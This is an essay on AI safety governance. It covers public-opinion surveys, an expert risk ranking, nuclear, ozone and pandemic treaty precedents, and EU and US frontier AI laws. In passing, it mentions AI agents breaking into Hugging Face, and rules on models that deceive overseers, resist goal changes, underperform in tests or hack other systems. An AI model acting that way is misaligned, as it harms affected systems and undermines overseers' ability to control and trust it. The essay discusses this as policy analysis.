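In April 2026, the US polling firm Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they wanted stricter AI rules even if these might cede the American lead to China. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it. A year earlier, though, the firm had found majorities for keeping America's lead and for slowing China down. Politicians on either side can therefore cite a majority, depending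 on whether they mention the trade-off.

Some survey questions don't make people choose between goals. AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and public values, asked people in several countries which three aspects of life AI regulation should protect. Human rights came first, followed by economic well-being and national security, but anyone who cared about all three could pick them all.

### Seven countries, including three middle-income ones

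Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, used a survey design that makes it harder for respondents to agree with everything. In December 2025, 14,239 people in seven countries compared pairs of invented proposals. Each proposal put either innovation or safety first, left oversight to either government or technology companies, and applied either nationally or internationally. Because these features varied at random, the researchers could estimate how much each feature affected people's choices.

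Proposals that put safety first won about 56 percent of the time and those that put innovation first about 44 percent. The gaps on the other two features were about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap suggests a milder preference for safety than the 86 percent agreement on the off-switch question, though the two figures aren't directly comparable.

| | Safety or innovation | Government or companies | International or national rules |
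|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Government | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety | Companies, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
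| China | No clear preference | Government | National |

The last column shows that people in the three middle-income countries without frontier developers would like international rules, while the two publics whose governments could make such rules work are indifferent or opposed. This is a problem for anyone who wants a common rule. Lundgren and Tallberg also find that respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs put less weight on safety than others do, and policymakers tend to come from that group.

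None of the seven countries is low-income. The survey company filled quotas by age, gender and education, but the samples may still leave out many of the poorest people in India or South Africa. The proposals dealt with AI at work, in policing and in war, so the results provide little evidence about public opinion on catastrophic risk outside war.

Trust in regulators varies even more than support for rules. In Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, 31 percent of people in the United States trust their own government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 54 percent on average worldwide and 76 percent in Indonesia. That may help explain why, in a Gallup survey, 72 percent of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems and only 48 percent wanted the government to do it.

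Benefit sharing hardly appears in these surveys. Gallup came closest when it also asked how the United States should develop its AI technology. About 42 percent preferred working with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19 percent with a few close allies, and 14 percent alone. But respondents didn't have to give anything up when choosing partners. A useful survey question would be whether people would pay higher taxes, or accept a smaller national lead, so that poorer countries could have access to AI.

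### How experts rank the race itself

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study in which experts ranked competition against other dangers. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's reasons and then revise their ratings. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts from 37 countries rated up to 24 risks for the following five years.

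Competitive dynamics, meaning races that push developers or states to release unsafe systems, tied for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts gave these races a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic results if governments and companies carry on as they are, and about 7 percent if they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce risks.

| | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With pragmatic measures |
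|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation and unfair distribution of benefits | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts seem to think that racing is easier to reduce than the concentration of power and benefits. Racing starts with a lower rating and still falls further, so the difference can't be due to higher-rated risks having more room to fall, an effect Saeri and colleagues caution about. The experts didn't say which measures they had in mind, so the fall isn't evidence for any particular rule.

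In these percentages, "catastrophic" includes a financial loss of more than $100 billion, so a catastrophe need not involve mass deaths. The risks overlap, since a race can cause disaster by producing dangerous capabilities, so the rows can't be added together. Of the people the researchers invited directly, only a fifth completed the survey. Europeans and North Americans made up 79 percent of the panel, and people who worry about AI were probably more willing to take part.

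Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. They had rated severity only for risks within their own expertise. When everyone chose their top three concerns from the full list, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common choices. Weapons ranked first and power centralisation second.

### Stated wishes and paid choices

Survey respondents mostly chose safety, while players in the race mostly chose Unsafe. These findings are compatible because respondents were choosing a rule for everyone, and someone who supports such a rule may still choose Unsafe when no rule binds the other players.

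That explanation doesn't cover the Change Research question, where American companies would follow stricter rules and Chinese ones might not. Respondents said they would accept falling behind, which most players wouldn't do for £2. Perhaps voters care more about safety than a player cares about a setback that hurts nobody else. But the respondents gave up nothing by answering, and nobody has asked them again after an actual loss to China, so a government shouldn't assume that voters would forgive it for such a loss.

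Researchers could connect the two kinds of evidence by letting the same players vote before they race, once on a limit on Unsafe choices that binds both players and once on a limit that binds only the voter. If most players accepted the first limit and rejected the second, that would be much better evidence of a rivalry conflict than a poll and a game with different participants.

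## Precedents from nuclear, ozone and pandemic agreements

States have bargained over dangerous technologies and materials before, with some accepting limits and others providing goods, money or know-how in return. The nuclear agreement has lasted more than fifty years despite serious breaches. The ozone agreement has almost eliminated the main chemicals it covers. The pandemic agreement still lacks an annex, and no state can sign it until the annex exists.

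### Nuclear help in exchange for inspections

In his "Atoms for Peace" speech to the United Nations in December 1953, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electricity generation. The agency ended up handling little uranium. Instead, the United States signed agreements with dozens of countries and supplied them directly with research reactors, fuel and training.

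The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, requires it to spread the benefits of atomic energy and to ensure, "so far as it is able", that its help serves no military purpose. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections of their nuclear material. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information. The five states that had tested weapons before 1967 kept them and promised only to negotiate in good faith on disarmament.

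Members fund the inspection part of the mandate mostly through compulsory dues, but the technical cooperation part depends on a fund of voluntary contributions. The fund's target in the early 2020s was roughly €90 million a year, or about €600,000 for each of some 150 recipient countries.

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty probably helped, as did the superpowers' promises to defend their allies. The treaty also had serious failures. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited the sites it had declared. The IAEA afterwards sought wider access through an Additional Protocol. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

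Researchers disagree about whether sharing nuclear technology helped weapons spread. In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries receiving more civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to seek and acquire weapons, especially if they later faced a security crisis. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Nicholas Miller found that countries with nuclear power programmes were not significantly more likely to seek weapons. He argues that such programmes attract scrutiny and make sanctions more costly. The studies measure different things, since a country can receive laboratories and training without building a power station. Both are observational, and some governments may have asked for help because they already wanted weapons.

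### India's test and the suppliers' response

In 1956 Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor, later named CIRUS, and the United States provided heavy water for it. India promised to use the reactor only for peaceful purposes, but the deal included no international inspections. The reactor turned some of its uranium into plutonium, which India separated in its own plant and used in a device it exploded on 18 May 1974. India called the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and said it had kept its promise. It had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the test did not violate that treaty.

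Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India but couldn't take back the reactor, which ran until 2010. A state that ships advanced chips in return for a promise about their use would be in much the same position.

Seven supplier countries, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in 1975 to agree on nuclear export rules. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its guidelines in 1978. The guidelines call for inspections of listed exports and restraint in selling enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce bomb material. That year France backed out of selling Pakistan a reprocessing plant, but Pakistan still built a bomb, using centrifuge designs taken from the Netherlands. In 1992 the group began requiring inspections of all a country's nuclear activities for most sales to countries not recognised as nuclear-weapon states.

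Developing countries complained that the suppliers were taking back what Article IV had promised. The conflict was direct, because the same plants that would have let a country make its own fuel could also have let it make nuclear weapons. The suppliers settled the matter without giving the buyers a vote. They were also inconsistent. In 2008 they exempted India from the 1992 condition, largely because the United States wanted a strategic partner, even though India's test had prompted them to meet in the first place.

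A later compromise was to share nuclear fuel without sharing the equipment used to enrich it. In 2019, the IAEA finished stocking a fuel bank in Kazakhstan with enough low-enriched uranium to load one large reactor. Cloud access to AI is similar, since it lets a country use AI without having the means to produce it.

### Ozone rules that paid countries to join

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in refrigerators and spray cans, and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Developing countries got a ten-year grace period if they used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person per year. This cap stopped them from using the delay to expand consumption without limit. Later amendments required rich countries to stop using CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, with a few exemptions.

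In 1990 the parties to the Montreal Protocol added a Multilateral Fund, which has since received more than $4 billion, mostly from rich governments. It pays the extra cost of complying. If a factory must replace equipment to make refrigerators without CFCs, the fund covers the conversion but not the factory's ordinary expenses. Rich and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on its executive committee. The first three-year budget was $160 million, to rise to $240 million if China and India joined. Both had joined by 1992.

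Members also banned trade in the chemicals with non-members, and later banned imports of products containing them, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed outside would lose suppliers and customers. These trade bans are the clearest precedent for what Ho and colleagues suggest for AI, which is to limit imports from uncertified countries.

Chemical companies at first resisted regulation of CFCs. DuPont, the largest producer, had looked into substitutes but saw no market for them while CFCs were cheaper. American companies also feared that the United States would regulate alone and leave the world market to European rivals. In 1986 DuPont supported international limits, which would restrict its competitors and create demand for substitutes that it was well placed to make. A common rule thus removed the conflict between regulating CFCs and competing with foreign companies.

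The rivalry was also mild because cutting ozone-depleting chemicals benefited a country even if it acted alone. Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates that, for a cost of $21 billion in either case, the United States would receive benefits of about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined the Montreal Protocol and $1.4 trillion if it cut only its own use.

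Every UN member state has joined the Montreal Protocol, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066. Compliance has been imperfect. Russia missed the 1996 deadline, and smugglers sold CFCs throughout the 1990s. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Another team traced at least 40 percent of the increase to eastern China, even though China had received money from the protocol's fund to stop using the chemical. Emissions fell after these findings became public. The main substitutes for CFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 members agreed to phase those down as well.

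### Indonesia withholds its influenza samples

For decades, countries sent influenza samples to a WHO network without asking for anything in return. *Influenza Virus Samples, International Law, and Global Health Diplomacy* (Fidler, 2008) explains why Indonesia stopped sharing its H5N1 bird flu samples in late 2006. An Australian company had developed a vaccine from an Indonesian strain, and WHO acknowledged that others had sought patents on modified versions of shared viruses without the supplying countries' consent. Indonesia objected that poor countries gave away samples and then couldn't afford the products made from them.

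Indonesia claimed ownership of the samples under the Convention on Biological Diversity, which gives states control over their genetic resources. Fidler thinks the convention fits this case badly, because governments want to eradicate a bird flu virus, not conserve it. But the network was not based on a treaty, and the new International Health Regulations required states to share "public health information" without mentioning samples. The United States insisted that the regulations still implied a duty to share samples without preconditions.

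The dispute continued after the United States and Japan offered $18 million in March 2007 to help six countries, including Indonesia, build vaccine-making capacity. Indonesia resumed some sharing of virus samples that September, according to *Sharing H5N1 Viruses to Stop a Global Influenza Pandemic*. Talks on a lasting arrangement stalled in 2009 over whether contracts for transferring samples should include benefits and limits on patents. *Attitudes towards transfers of human tissue samples across borders* reports that developing countries wanted both and developed countries wanted neither.

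The Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework of May 2011 settled the matter for influenza. Manufacturers that use the network pay an annual contribution and sign contracts promising to supply products in a pandemic. WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation* reports that the framework has collected $350 million, supported 86 countries and secured about 11 percent of future pandemic vaccine production through more than 100 contracts. Divided evenly, the money would be about $4 million per country over the whole period. Huvos (2026), in *Message from the Head of the PIP Framework Secretariat, Anne Huvos*, calls the framework the only functioning global system of its kind for public health, though as its head she has an interest in its reputation.

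The contributions are real, but the vaccine promises are untested because no influenza pandemic has occurred since 2011. WHO distributed vaccines and antivirals to developing countries in the 2009 pandemic, though the virologist Malik Peiris says in *One world, one health* that there wasn't enough for everybody. The framework covers only influenza, so it gave WHO no claim on Covid-19 vaccines.

### The Pandemic Agreement and its missing annex

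After Covid-19, WHO members negotiated a broader agreement and adopted it on 20 May 2025. The text ("The World and Japan" Database, 2025) sets up a system for sharing dangerous pathogens and their genetic sequences "on an equal footing" with the resulting benefits. During a pandemic, each participating manufacturer would aim to make 20 percent of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that share and reserve the rest for sale at affordable prices.

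Rich countries conceded less on technology transfer. According to the Lowy Institute's *World Health Assembly adopts historic pandemic agreement*, the transfer duties are discretionary because some high-income countries wanted to protect what their industries own. The United States, home to several of the largest drug companies, took no part in the final talks, and the BBC's *WHO agrees legally binding pandemic treaty* reports that the agreement won't bind it.

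Members left the sharing system's working rules to the annex. Once the World Health Assembly adopts the annex, states can sign the agreement, which takes effect after 60 ratifications. In May 2026 the Assembly gave negotiators another year. Their ninth round ended on 13 November 2026 with progress but no final text. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) lists three more rounds between January and March, and WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) gives May 2027 as the target.

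The main dispute is over when users of the system take on obligations. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) describes two proposals. African governments want supplying countries to keep control of samples and raw data, and users to accept binding duties early. The European Union would link existing laboratories and databases under shared rules, with several kinds of access. The EU and other industrialised countries warn that imposing duties on even the earliest research could slow it, burden small companies and lead users to bypass the system.

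Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that control over pathogens gives countries reliable leverage, because manufacturers can often find another source. For example, Brazilian law held up access to Zika samples in 2016, but according to *Application of the Nagoya Protocol to veterinary pathogens*, the terms stopped mattering when the virus reached Puerto Rico, where American researchers could get it easily. Love would impose benefit-sharing duties when governments authorise and buy the finished products. Cullinan (2026), in *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*, reports that Pakistan's delegate replied to a similar argument in November by saying that countries share quickly when they can see what they will get back.

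Voluntary payments look like a poor alternative. A UN fund for sharing the benefits of genetic data from plants, animals and microbes was expected to raise about $1 billion a year from companies. By 10 November 2026 it had received $10,588, according to Asianet Newsable's *Global Biodiversity Fund Still Awaits Corporate Payments* (2026).

### How well the three cases fit AI

| | Nuclear | Ozone | Pandemics | AI |
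|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can one separate the dangerous form from the useful one? | Partly: reactor fuel differs from bomb material, but some plants can make both | Yes, once substitutes existed | Partly: a vaccine is safe to share, but the virus behind it may not be | For narrow tools, often; for general-purpose models, hardly |
| How visible are violations? | Fairly visible at declared sites, much less at secret ones | Visible in the air, after a delay | Hard to see when someone withholds a sample or downloads a sequence | Large data centres are visible, but copied models are not |
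| How many suppliers are there? | Few | Few large producers | Few large vaccine makers; any country may have the virus | Few for the best chips and models, many for weaker models |
| Who holds the technology? | Mostly states | Companies | States hold samples, companies hold products | Mostly companies |
| How fast does it change? | Over decades | Over years | Viruses within weeks, vaccines within months | Within months |

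Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to between 3 and 5 percent, while weapons typically need about 90 percent, and inspectors can measure the difference. Inspectors have no comparable measurement for a general-purpose AI model, because the same ability to find software flaws serves both defenders and attackers. Even safety research can be hard to share. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures advance AI capabilities or depend on them.

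The ozone agreement has the best record of the three, but its success depended on conditions that AI mostly lacks. Scientists caught the CFC-11 violation by sampling the air, and nothing comparable would reveal a secret training run. DuPont could also sell a substitute that did the same job as the banned product. An AI developer would be in a similar position only if it had a safer system that customers found about as useful, and if the rules kept its rivals' riskier systems off the market. The ten-year grace period was a reasonable time to convert refrigerator factories, but in AI it would exempt a country's developers for many generations of models.

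Nuclear supplier controls are a better precedent for advanced chips, because a few countries dominate the supply of chips, as a few once dominated the supply of reactors. But nuclear suppliers took four years after India's test to publish their guidelines, which would be very slow for AI. The Zika case is a better guide for AI models, because a developer that withholds its model to enforce safety duties loses its leverage once a similar model is available elsewhere.

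The pandemic talks also show how hard poorer countries may bargain over AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Global Governance of AI* predicts that many countries behind the frontier will take part in AI rules only if they get a share of the benefits. But Indonesia had virus samples that richer countries urgently wanted. Most countries without frontier developers have nothing as valuable to withhold, except perhaps access to their markets, so they may have to settle for less than Indonesia asked for.

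### Scholars who reject the nuclear comparison

Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a British think tank, argued in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) that everyone had seen what nuclear weapons could do before states negotiated controls, whereas claims that AI threatens human existence remained unproven. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents has since made loss of control less hypothetical, but it did far less harm than the bombing of Hiroshima. The difference still explains why governments might refuse intrusive inspections, but it doesn't show that they would be right to wait for a disaster.

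Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to non-proliferation itself in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They think governments can't keep AI capabilities from spreading, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching any given capability keeps falling. Trying to stop the spread would also, in their view, concentrate the technology in a few companies, whose failures would then affect everyone. They would rather make society resilient, for example by helping defenders use AI to find and fix software flaws.

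The argument for resilience is strong for capabilities that are already cheap, and resilience would suit benefit sharing because it calls for wide access. The argument is weaker where defence is much slower than attack. Programmers can patch a server within hours, but vaccinating a population takes much longer. Controls on the newest systems could be worthwhile even if they only delay the spread, provided governments use the time to prepare. Nuclear export controls didn't stop Pakistan from building a bomb, and similar controls on AI may achieve no more than a delay.

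## Laws in force in the European Union and the United States

Legislators in the European Union and several American states have passed laws that impose safety duties on frontier AI developers. In the EU, California and New York, they also delayed or dropped some duties, partly because companies and officials argued that these would hold back local industry. Comparing drafts with final texts gives some idea of which goals legislators compromise on to pass a law.

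### European duties for the most capable models

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024. It bans a few practices, sets detailed duties for high-risk systems (such as software that screens job applicants), and has separate rules for general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These duties have applied since August 2025. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and to order a model off the market.

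According to the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the duties bind any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever it is based. Complying therefore does not put a French developer at a disadvantage to an American one within that market. Safety and competitiveness still conflict outside Europe, where a company that never sells in the EU can compete without paying for compliance.

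A code of practice from July 2025 explains what the duties mean. Companies don't have to sign it, but signing is the simplest way to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Signatories to that chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, which means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

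The code is the closest thing in European law to an alignment requirement. Signatories must consider whether a model departs from human intentions, deceives its overseers, resists changes to its goals or might deliberately underperform in tests. They must document their argument about alignment, but the code largely lets each company decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. The company promises not to proceed if the model exceeds that level. It sends a report on the model to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, but doesn't need the office's approval before release.

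The Act also leaves a gap by excluding research, testing and development on a model that has not yet reached the market. Under the code, signatories should assess risks during development, but that probably doesn't help with a purely internal research model, like the one most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were running.

### What the Digital Omnibus postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The main change delayed the duties for high-risk systems. Duties for stand-alone systems used in employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure moved from August 2026 to December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. Duties for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

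The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* notes that it doesn't suspend any obligation that already applied, including the existing bans. The Omnibus also added bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented. It simplifies paperwork for small and some medium-sized companies, according to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), and gives the AI Office a larger enforcement role, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

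The official reasons were mostly practical. The adopted text from the Council of the EU cites delays in preparing technical standards, which tell companies how to meet the duties. The European Commission's original proposal also cites member states' delays in designating their authorities, and warns that both delays could raise compliance costs and slow innovation. If that is the whole explanation, this was a budget conflict in which Europe had too few people ready to write standards and carry out inspections, a shortage that time would fix.

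The lack of standards may not be the only reason for the delay. The Commission first proposed to tie the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of standards, but the final law sets fixed dates, so companies keep the extra time even if the standards arrive early. The law postpones protections against unfair hiring software and faulty medical devices but keeps the timetable for rules aimed at catastrophic risk. Those priorities are reasonable for someone who worries mainly about catastrophe, but less so for a job applicant whom a faulty system rejects in 2027.

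### What California gave up to get a law

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. He objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost instead of how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener.

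New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating amendments that brought it close to California's law.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (since January 2026) | RAISE Act (from January 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers whose training run exceeds 10^26 operations and $100 million | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in yearly revenue | Much the same as SB 53 |
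| Dangerous models | No release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer publishes a safety framework and must follow it | Much the same as SB 53 |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required | Not required | Not required |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Largest penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, 30% for repeats | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million |

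The compromise, SB 53, replaced a legal standard for safety with a duty to publish a safety framework. A developer with a weak framework complies as long as it follows it. Journalists and rivals can criticise the framework, and a developer that quietly drops a promised test breaks the law, so the framework is more binding than a voluntary pledge. However, nobody in the state government can block a model for being too dangerous.

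SB 53 includes some alignment duties. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from using models in-house, which covers some of what the EU leaves out. But loss of control counts as a reportable incident only if it causes death or injury. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, which caused no reported physical injuries, would have to qualify under another category of incident.

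Illinois's SB 315 restores one of the features California dropped, annual audits, starting in 2028. Their value depends on the standard auditors apply. If auditors check only whether a company followed its own framework, they will catch violations of the framework but not low standards within it. Even then, the company would no longer be the only judge of its own compliance.

### Federal attempts to override the states

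The Trump administration and parts of the industry want one light national standard instead of many state laws, but Congress has so far not passed one. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December President Trump signed an order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some broadband money. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the administration's main attempts since then, including a legislative framework and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement, has been a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that the president and the commission lack the power to override state law this way.

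Pressure sometimes blocks or weakens state AI laws without a legal override. In Utah, Republican state legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier AI bill with much the same thresholds as California's law. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which failed there after passing a House committee without dissent. Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one in May 2026, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department.

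In Congress, supporters of overriding state AI laws have had to offer safety rules in exchange. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. It would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years and required twice-yearly audits of frontier developers, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers signed a letter against the freeze.

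In July the two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Those duties make up most of the state frontier laws. In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Trahan published an outline of a new version that would override weaker state laws but let states keep stricter ones. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build their successors (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

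A federal minimum standard would be hard to apply to a state law that is stricter in some parts and weaker in others. If the federal law required every incident report within 72 hours, California's 24-hour rule for imminent danger would be stricter, but its 15-day rule for all other incidents would be weaker. A court could uphold the 24-hour rule and strike down the 15-day rule, or it could judge the law as a whole. Companies would probably have to wait for a lawsuit to find out which.

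At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, argued that inconsistent state rules burden small businesses most and could make some services withdraw from a state. His main example was online safety laws that demand age checks while restricting the data companies could use for them (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). That conflict is a real difficulty, but it doesn't come from the frontier laws, whose heaviest duties apply only to companies with $500 million in revenue.

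### The White House Accord

The administration's own safety measure is the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page, which the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed with the president. It has four layers of control:

- The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, and ensures that they don't hack or enter other systems "in unintended ways".
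- An internal team checks that the monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and ensures that someone acts on them.

On paper, the first layer goes further on alignment than California's law because it covers the model's behaviour during training and applies even if no one is hurt. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company can choose an auditor it likes and a test it expects to pass. The text also sets no deadline or penalty. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the text does include a statement that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. A federal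 task force, the Super Intelligence Force, must report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February 2027.

The Accord does very little harm to its signatories' competitiveness, since all the leading American developers signed it and, as Gan concluded, it won't slow the race. If a signatory found that its newest model breaks into other systems, the board committee would be the only check on its release.

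### What the rules cost

The best-known cost figures for the AI Act are forecasts that a team led by Andrea Renda made for the European Commission in 2021, by listing the tasks in the draft law and pricing the labour. For a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 and outside verification another €3,000 to €7,500, together 5 to 9 percent of the system's price. A company without a quality management system would also have to spend €193,000 to €330,000 to set one up, which is a lot for a small firm with one product.

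The Center for Data Innovation, part of a Washington think tank that takes money from technology companies, used some of the same data but reached a far larger estimate. *How Much Will the Artificial Intelligence Act Cost Europe?* (2021) put the total at €31 billion over five years and predicted that AI investment would fall by almost 20 percent. Renda and two colleagues replied that the calculation applied a cost to all AI spending when it should have applied only to high-risk systems, which the Commission expected to make up 5 to 15 percent of all systems. If the share were 10 percent and everything else stayed the same, the estimate would fall to about €3 billion. Renda was defending his own work, but he seems to be right on this point.

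Neither side can check its forecast yet. The high-risk duties have never applied, and after the Omnibus they won't until December 2027.

In the United States, the chief economist of the trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue, because he expects AI to be adopted faster without state laws. About 94 percent of the figure therefore depends on the assumption that state laws slow adoption. The estimate also covers AI laws of every kind, so it provides almost no information about the cost of a safety framework at a frontier developer.

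Economists have measured the effects of an older digital law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in 2018. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market after the regulation took effect, and the number of new ones fell by half. This is much better evidence than any forecast, and it shows that a digital rule can sharply reduce market entry. But the GDPR applied to everyone who handled personal data, including a student with a free app, who would be exempt from a frontier AI law with a revenue threshold.

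Evidence on model availability is mostly anecdotal. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from Europe and blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment. The dispute was mainly about training on personal data, so it is evidence about the effects of the GDPR more than those of the AI Act.

A developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue could face an EU fine of $600 million, while California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, or 0.005 percent of that revenue. A company that large might rationally treat the California fine as a business expense, although it would care about the publicity.

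### Whether rules cost a country its lead

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the broader position that a country should put off safety oversight until it has secured its lead. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if the lead lasts, safety rules slow developers substantially, and arriving first makes the country safer despite the rush.

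On the first point, Abiri cites Stanford's measurements. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers, fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. But when the leader nears full marks on a test, the gap has to shrink even if the leader is still extending its lead on harder problems, and users' votes on everyday questions have the same weakness. Even a lead of a few months could matter a lot if AI systems speed up the research that produces their successors.

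Fast diffusion also complicates Abiri's case for regulation. If rivals match any model within months, a country that regulates alone loses little, but it delays dangerous capabilities only briefly. It can still protect its own residents from badly tested products. For catastrophic risk, the argument supports a common rule among countries much more strongly than national regulation.

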